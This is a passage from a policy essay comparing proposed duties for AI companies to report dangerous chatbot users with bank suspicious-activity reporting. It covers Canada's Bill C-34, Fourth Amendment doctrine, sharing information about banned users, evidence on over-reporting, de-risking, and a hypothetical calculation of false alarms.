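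Laidlaw expected that a legal minimum would probably be close to OpenAI's existing policy. In that case, the law would have made no difference at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI applied its policy and decided not to report the account. The standard in Bill C-34 doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so it might well have covered the account, but the standard is only advisory.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to the whole idea. He said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would not want Google to monitor their email and report on it, and that chatbots are not much different. One reply is that OpenAI was already scanning chats, and its staff had read the messages before anyone proposed a law. A duty that applied only after a human review would add no scanning at first, although companies might later scan more or less because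 of it. Geist thought OpenAI's process sounded reasonable, but he wanted companies to be more open about their standards. Section 58 would largely achieve that openness.

### Who reads the report, and who hears about it

Banks send their reports to FinCEN, while OpenAI and Anthropic have called the police directly. A local police force may have little experience with chat logs, and the company has to work out which force to call. OpenAI had no direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement until ministers asked for one after the shooting.

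A specialist agency could receive reports from every company and pass on only the serious ones, as Canada's financial intelligence agency already does with bank reports. Diab objects that the agency would still be working from fragments of conversation, and that companies would still have to scan millions of private chats to supply them. The first problem seems fixable if the law lets the agency check names against police records, where it would have learned about the guns in Tumbler Ridge. But companies would have to scan private chats no matter who receives the reports.

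A bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them. An AI company would find this secrecy harder to keep if it also banned the user, because the ban would reveal that the company had noticed the user's behavior. The company could leave the account open while the police investigate, but it would then be providing a service to someone it considers dangerous.

Bill C-34 gives social media users some protection against mistakes. If a company blocks a post as suspected child sexual abuse material or a nonconsensual intimate image, it must notify the user and consider the user's reply. The bill's chatbot sections contain nothing similar for a user whose conversation a company sends to the police. They could at least require the company to tell the user once an investigation has ended without charges.

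AI companies would also need a safe harbor like the one banks have. The emergency exception covers only urgent danger of death or serious injury, so it would not clearly protect a company that reports fraud or a slow-moving plot. Bill C-34 does not appear to give companies similar protection.

Companies also face lawsuits for doing too little. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* describes a suit alleging that a user's conversations gave OpenAI "unmistakable notice" that he was unstable. OpenAI had suspended his account and restored it after human review, and police later arrested him over bomb threats and assault. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, argues in The Epoch Times that Bill C-34 would create similar pressure. He says its vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to report too much.

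Neilson also argues that, despite section 12, section 51 forces companies to monitor everything, because a chatbot can't interrupt a dangerous conversation without recognizing it. That is true, but the model already processes every message to answer it. The model could direct the user to a crisis line without storing a flag or showing the conversation to an employee. Regulators could write that limit into the rules.

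### What the Fourth Amendment allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to search something private. But the amendment gives bank customers little protection. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the BSA. De Mello Barreto highlights three reasons: the government still needed legal process to see the records banks kept, the rules covered specific kinds of transactions, and they had a clear link to law enforcement.

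Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records. The ruling is part of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover everything a user types into a chatbot.

Courts have since made exceptions for more revealing kinds of data. A federal appeals court protected emails held by a provider in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and the Supreme Court protected records of a phone's past locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In *Carpenter*, the Court considered how revealing the data was, how much it covered, and whether its collection was "inescapable and automatic".

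Chats do well on the first test, since people tell chatbots things they would never write on a deposit slip. They increasingly meet the second as more people use chatbots. De Mello Barreto considers the third the weakest for chats, because users choose what to type. The comparison with email may be more persuasive, because *Warshak* protected email even though people also choose what to write in it. That analysis predates the Supreme Court's review of *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police demands for the location data of every phone near a crime scene, so anyone relying on *Carpenter* should check it against *Chatrie*.

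If courts do protect chats, it will matter a great deal whether the law requires companies to search them, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service by choice. In *United States v. Rosenow*, an appeals court upheld the child-abuse-material law because it left providers free not to search, explaining that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

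Wheeler's plan would take away that freedom. If the government fines a company for inadequate monitoring, a court could treat the monitoring as a warrantless government search and exclude the messages from trial. Banks don't have this problem because of *Miller*. The government could argue that users consented in the terms of service, but de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether such consent is enough.

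A duty only to report avoids this problem but gives companies a reason not to look, since a company that never scans its chats never learns of anything it would have to report. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports child sexual abuse material from public Facebook feeds but can't see it in WhatsApp's encrypted messages. AI companies could similarly avoid seeing chats by running their models on users' own devices or, eventually, by computing on encrypted data. For a bank, by contrast, failing to look is itself a violation under the "reason to suspect" standard.

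A disclosure rule like the one in Bill C-34 could partly avoid this problem. If a US law made companies publish whether they monitor chats, how they decide whether to call the police and how often they call, customers and legislators would know which companies don't monitor chats. Companies would still be free not to search, so the reasoning in *Rosenow* should still apply.

### A banned user who moves to another company

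One reason De Mello Barreto gives for central reporting is that a user banned by one AI company can move to a competitor that doesn't know what the user did. For example, someone banned for spending weeks asking a model for help in attacking a water utility could sign up with another company the next day.

Section 314 of the PATRIOT Act gives banks two ways to deal with such a customer. Under Section 314(b), financial institutions that register with FinCEN may voluntarily share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and the law protects them from being sued for it. Under Section 314(a), FinCEN sends institutions the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of either crime. The institutions search their recent records, normally within two weeks, and report whether they have a match. Investigators then need a subpoena or other legal process to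 get the records.

An AI version of Section 314(b) would let the first company tell the second who the user was and why it had banned the account, so the second could watch for the same behavior. But banks verify their customers' identities, while a chatbot user may need only an email address to sign up. The water utility attacker would probably go unnoticed after signing up with a new email address and a different payment card. OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account even though it was on OpenAI's own service and finding it didn't depend on anyone else's data.

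Sharing would therefore work best for customers who have already passed an identity check, such as Wheeler's large API customers. It could also spread mistakes. If every company copied the first one's ban, a novelist whose thriller was mistaken for plans for a real crime could lose access to all of their services. Companies would need to share the reason for the ban as well as the user's name, so that each could make its own decision.

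An AI version of Section 314(a) would help only once an investigator had a name. It might have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where the police knew the future shooter and OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account. If the police had asked AI companies about the name, and the account details had matched, they could have applied for a warrant to read the chats. However, Section 314(a) requires reasonable suspicion of terrorism or money laundering. A version broad enough to cover this case would let the police ask about people whose only known problem was a mental-health crisis.

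AI companies already share some information without such a law. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The report covers seven kinds of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Wheeler notes that Anthropic gave authorities technical indicators of the attack after the 2025 extortion case. Such indicators help others recognize the same methods, but may not identify the same person under a new account.

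### Models that anyone can download

None of these duties covers someone who downloads an openly released model and runs it on their own computer, because no company sees the conversation. Wheeler doesn't consider this a serious concern, since the most capable open models are too large for most people to run at home. Those people need a company to host the model, and that company could have the reporting duty. But Wheeler concedes that a US law would reach only US hosts, and a user planning a serious crime could choose a foreign one.

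A hosting company may also know less than a company that runs its own chatbot. Some hosts only rent out chips and can't see what a customer's model is writing. Others run the model for businesses that build their own products on it. Meta's documentation for its Llama 4 model makes those developers responsible for the risks of their products, according to Brinsa. The business that deals directly with the user could be a small firm with no one assigned to review threats on weekends. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that firm or its host must report, and exempting small firms would give people an obvious way to avoid monitoring.

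## Whether bank reporting works, and what it costs

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs). Nobody knows how much crime these reports prevent, and some economists think the government would learn more from fewer reports.

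### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

The best-known version of that argument comes from the economist Előd Takáts, whose 2006 paper *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* compares banks to the boy in the fable who raised so many false alarms that the villagers stopped listening. The final version appeared in a journal in 2011.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may be money laundering. The bank can pay to examine the transaction, which gives it a clue that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, and filing one has a small additional cost. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the clue, because a short form can't convey everything a bank knows about a customer. It then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting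 an innocent customer.

The bank's behavior then depends on the fine:

- If the fine is low, paying it now and then is cheaper than examining transactions, so the bank doesn't look and reports nothing.
- In a middle range, the bank examines the transaction and reports it only if the clue points to crime. The government prosecutes the most money laundering in this range.
- If the fine is very high, the bank reports everything, including transactions that look innocent. The reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate, so prosecutions fall back to where they were with no reports at all. Society is worse off than before, since it now also pays for the examining and filing.

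A simplified rule, which is not Takáts's own formula, shows how the fine changes the bank's cut-off. Suppose the bank pays the fine every time it fails to report a real crime. Reporting is then the cheaper choice whenever

chance of crime > cost of filing ÷ fine.

If filing a report costs a bank $100 and the fine for failing to report a criminal is $10,000, the bank reports any customer with more than a 1% chance of being a criminal. If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the cut-off falls to 0.01%.

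Real cut-offs are higher, because the government discovers only some of the missed cases. If it found one in ten, the two cut-offs would be 10% and 0.1%. Filing can also cost far more than $100. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a trade group for large banks, surveyed 15 of its members and estimated that each SAR takes 21.41 hours of work. At an assumed $50 an hour, a needless report would cost about $1,070, which is still far less than a $1 million fine.

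In the model, fines should go down as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more thoroughly, so it is more likely to discover that a bank missed one, and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. By this reasoning, the tougher penalties that followed the September 11 attacks were an understandable mistake.

Takáts suggests lowering fines, or promising banks with a good reporting record that they won't be fined for a certain period. More unusually, he also suggests charging banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would preserve the incentive without making banking more expensive overall.

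### Evidence for and against the theory

Takáts found that US data up to 2004 fit the theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. But money laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999, even though estimates of how much money was laundered hardly changed.

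This is weak evidence, because much else changed after September 11, including what federal investigators spent their time on. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which money laundering was the most serious charge, so they leave out cases where a SAR helped convict someone of a worse crime.

There is better evidence that institutions report defensively. In a survey of credit unions by their trade association, 45% of respondents said they did so, according to CUInsight's *NAFCU’s June Economic & CU Monitor focuses on BSA examinations, SAR filings*. An expert interviewed by Thomson Reuters knew of regulators penalizing institutions only for filing SARs late or not at all, never for filing too many.

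It is harder to establish whether this pressure makes the reports worse, and two Italian studies disagree. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. It compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones, before and after the inspections. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk in every report it receives, and high-risk and low-risk reports increased to a similar extent. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action.

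Supervisors didn't choose banks for inspection at random, so the inspected banks may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also worked for the two authorities that carried out the inspections. Disciplinary action could be as mild as a letter of reprimand, which is far less severe than the fines that worried Takáts. In Takáts's model, some pressure improves reporting, so the model and the inspection results could both be right.

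dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, looked at Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, after the country told banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. Banks filed more reports relative to the amount of underlying crime, which suggests that they needed less evidence to file one. The share of analyzed reports that the intelligence unit dismissed rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009. The researchers conclude that banks did cry wolf, but that deterrence held up.

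Their evidence for crying wolf is weak after 2010. By 2011 the dismissal rate had dropped to 4%, although banks were filing more reports than ever. The researchers credit a new computer system at the intelligence unit, but faster processing doesn't obviously explain why the unit dismissed a smaller share of the reports it analyzed. They also had no data on cases that banks missed, and inferred from their model that banks were missing fewer.

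How supervisors treat banks may matter as much as the size of the fines. Gara and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of the Netherlands and the United States, which had both moved from fixed reporting rules to judgments of risk. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors put more effort into educating banks. In the United States, which relied more on harsh penalties, banks filed more reports, but the reports did not become more informative.

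### What investigators do with the reports

Critics of the system often cite a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which found that banks had filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017 and that about 4% had led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute represents banks that would like to file less, but the bigger problem with the 4% figure is that banks only know about follow-up that involves them, such as a subpoena. An investigator can find a SAR in FinCEN's database years later and use it without the bank ever hearing of it.

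Investigators do search the database. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, though 61.4 million came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, and many of those were presumably automatic. In a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used BSA reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. This suggests the reports are widely used, but the figure includes staff who used them only once in those four years.

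The IRS's criminal investigators keep better records. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one Bank Secrecy Act report about the main suspect, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. So the reports seem to help mainly with cases that investigators already have. The 88.6% is also partly due to how common the reports are, since anyone who runs a cash business is likely to have some currency transaction reports on file.

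Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, draws a harsher conclusion. Anthony estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations that year, and that about 275 of them began with one of the 28.7 million BSA reports filed. The 275 covers only cases that began with a SAR. Including CTRs and other reports, the same method gives about 308. The comparison also sets every report in the country against the cases of one fairly small agency. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to BSA reports in the same year, but FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases began with a report.

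Anthony's main argument still holds after these corrections. If the reports are useful mostly after investigators suspect someone, the government could get a warrant for that person's records instead of collecting reports on millions of people. A central database tells investigators which banks to ask, but FinCEN can already find accounts by sending banks suspects' names under Section 314(a). In fiscal year 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and businesses, and institutions found 64,259 matches. The IRS figures suggest that SARs sometimes point to people nobody yet suspects, which a search by name can't do.

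FinCEN also cites a survey in which 90% of about 1,400 database users said the data had helped them identify new leads, but it cautions in a footnote that low response rates may make the results less useful. Better evidence would require agencies to record when a report made a difference, and they mostly don't. According to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO found that the lack of records also prevents FinCEN from telling banks which of their reports were useful. Banks therefore file millions of reports with little idea of what makes one useful.

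### Costs, seizures and deterrence

The banks in the 2018 study spent $2.4 billion and employed 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work, according to the American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2019). That works out to $3,750 for each of their 640,000 suspicious activity reports, but the money also paid for customer checks and currency transaction reports.

GAO examined 11 banks of different sizes and estimated that complying with the BSA cost them between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Eleven banks are too few to estimate a national total, but it makes sense that small banks spend a larger share of their expenses on compliance, since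 even a tiny bank needs a compliance program.

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the most quoted and bleakest estimate of the benefits, putting the effect of these policies on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. Worldwide, the authorities recover about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Pol says he used a "broad brush" and describes the data as poorly validated. Nobody can measure criminal income directly, so the 0.1% is better read as "very little" than as a precise figure.

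Measuring the policy by seizures also misses deterrence. If a drug dealer keeps cash at home because a bank would report it, the policy has made crime harder without producing a SAR or a seizure.

*Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) found signs of such an effect in the United States. Banks under more pressure to make profits adopted laxer reporting policies, which attracted criminal customers and led to more suspicious activity. If criminals seek out lax banks, they must be avoiding strict ones. A rise in SARs is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from more careful banks or from more crime.

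Some criminals who avoid strict banks just move their business elsewhere. Alessandro Peri, an economist who co-wrote a recent paper on money laundering, found that international rules against it in one part of the world can cause it to take hold in another, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). A country that measured only its own crime would overstate what its rules had achieved.

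### Reforms, and reports written by AI

Recent US reforms follow part of Takáts's advice. The April 2026 enforcement proposal would lower the fine a bank can expect for missing a single case, and the October 2025 guidance is meant to cut weak reports about deposits near $10,000. After the guidance came out, the consultancy Treliant advised banks to check whether their structuring reports were "overly-defensive".

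None of these measures charges a bank for filing a needless report. The penalties for missing crime also remain large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, in three cases that included TD Bank. A compliance officer who remembers that case may keep filing needless reports regardless of the guidance. The latest annual figures end just before the guidance was issued, so they can't show whether banks have changed their behavior.

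AI is making reports cheaper to write. In the simplified rule above, cutting the filing cost from $100 to $1 lowers the bank's cut-off as much as raising the fine a hundredfold would. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology could cause crying wolf in this way, and proposed raising the reporting fee to compensate.

Australia may be seeing the start of this. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity* reports that officials from AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, met several banks to urge them to use AI more carefully when writing reports. The officials reportedly reprimanded one of the banks. Katie Miller, the agency's deputy chief executive, said it did not want a flood of "low-quality" reports and warned that banks might be filing large numbers just to avoid penalties.

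But AUSTRAC is also getting too few reports. It found that 98% of Australia's wealth management businesses filed none in 2025, and that three firms filed nearly two-thirds of the sector's total. A fee per report would discourage banks from filing too much, but it would also give the businesses that file nothing another reason not to report.

### Customers who aren't worth the trouble

A bank can also avoid the fine and the paperwork by closing the account. De-risking is the practice of dropping whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. In 2018 a banking industry representative told the Senate that banks were leaving regions and types of business that regulators considered high-risk (Baer, in *Testimony of Greg Baer*).

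The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking identified three groups that had often lost bank accounts or struggled to get them: small and medium-sized money transmitters, which many immigrants use to send money home; charities working in dangerous countries; and foreign banks that send few payments through US banks. It found that profitability was the main reason. Compliance costs reduce the profit on an account, so a low-revenue customer can lose one without doing anything suspicious.

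Regulators sometimes encourage banks to drop customers. After asking banks to look harder at tobacco shops, which can launder the profits of illegal cigarettes, AUSTRAC praised banks that had "exited high risk customers" whose risks they couldn't manage. Dropping those customers may well have hurt criminals, but a bank that gets praise for closing accounts and fines for missing crimes has little reason to keep an honest shopkeeper who is expensive to check.

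Compute providers could face the same choice. Suppose that checking a foreign customer's owners costs $5,000 a year and that the provider's profit margin is 20%. A university laboratory abroad that rents $20,000 worth of chips a year brings in $4,000 in profit, so the provider loses money by keeping it. A customer that spends $2 million brings in $400,000 and is worth checking, even if it is much more likely to be a front for someone else. Egan and Heim's plan would mostly avoid this problem, because small customers would get only light checks.

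The sums are smaller for model providers, but so are the margins. One half-hour review by staff who cost $40 an hour uses up a month's revenue from a user who pays $20 a month. If the user keeps triggering reviews, the cheapest response is to close the account, which might belong to a nurse who asks about overdoses or to someone writing in a language that the filter handles badly. Losing a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a bank account because the user can switch to another one, but that is less true if every provider has the same incentive to close such accounts.

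### False alarms among a billion users

In a hypothetical example with assumed error rates, a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. An automatic filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Employees review each flagged account and report 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms to the police.

| Stage | Users planning violence | Other users | Share planning violence |
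|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | About 1 million | 0.09% |
| Reported after human review | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |

Even with a filter that sounds accurate, more than 99.9% of the people flagged are harmless, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. Human review removes most of these false alarms, but the police still receive about 10,800 reports, of which roughly one in 13 identifies a dangerous user, and the company misses 190 dangerous users. At five minutes per account, the reviews take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 40 people.

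Now suppose a new law heavily fines the company for every case it misses. Reviewers become more cautious and pass on 95% of the real cases, but also 5% of the false alarms. The police receive 45 more real cases and about 40,000 more false ones, and only 1.7% of the reports are now real. If they can investigate only 10,000 reports and can't tell which are real, they will reach about 170 of the people planning violence, compared with about 750 under the old rules.

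The company would do better to reduce the filter's false alarms. If the filter flagged 0.01% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, and the reviewers went back to their original standard, the police would receive the same 810 real cases among about 1,800 reports. Catching 99% of dangerous users instead of 90%, with the original rate of false alarms, would add 81 real cases, but the police would still receive nearly 10,900 reports.
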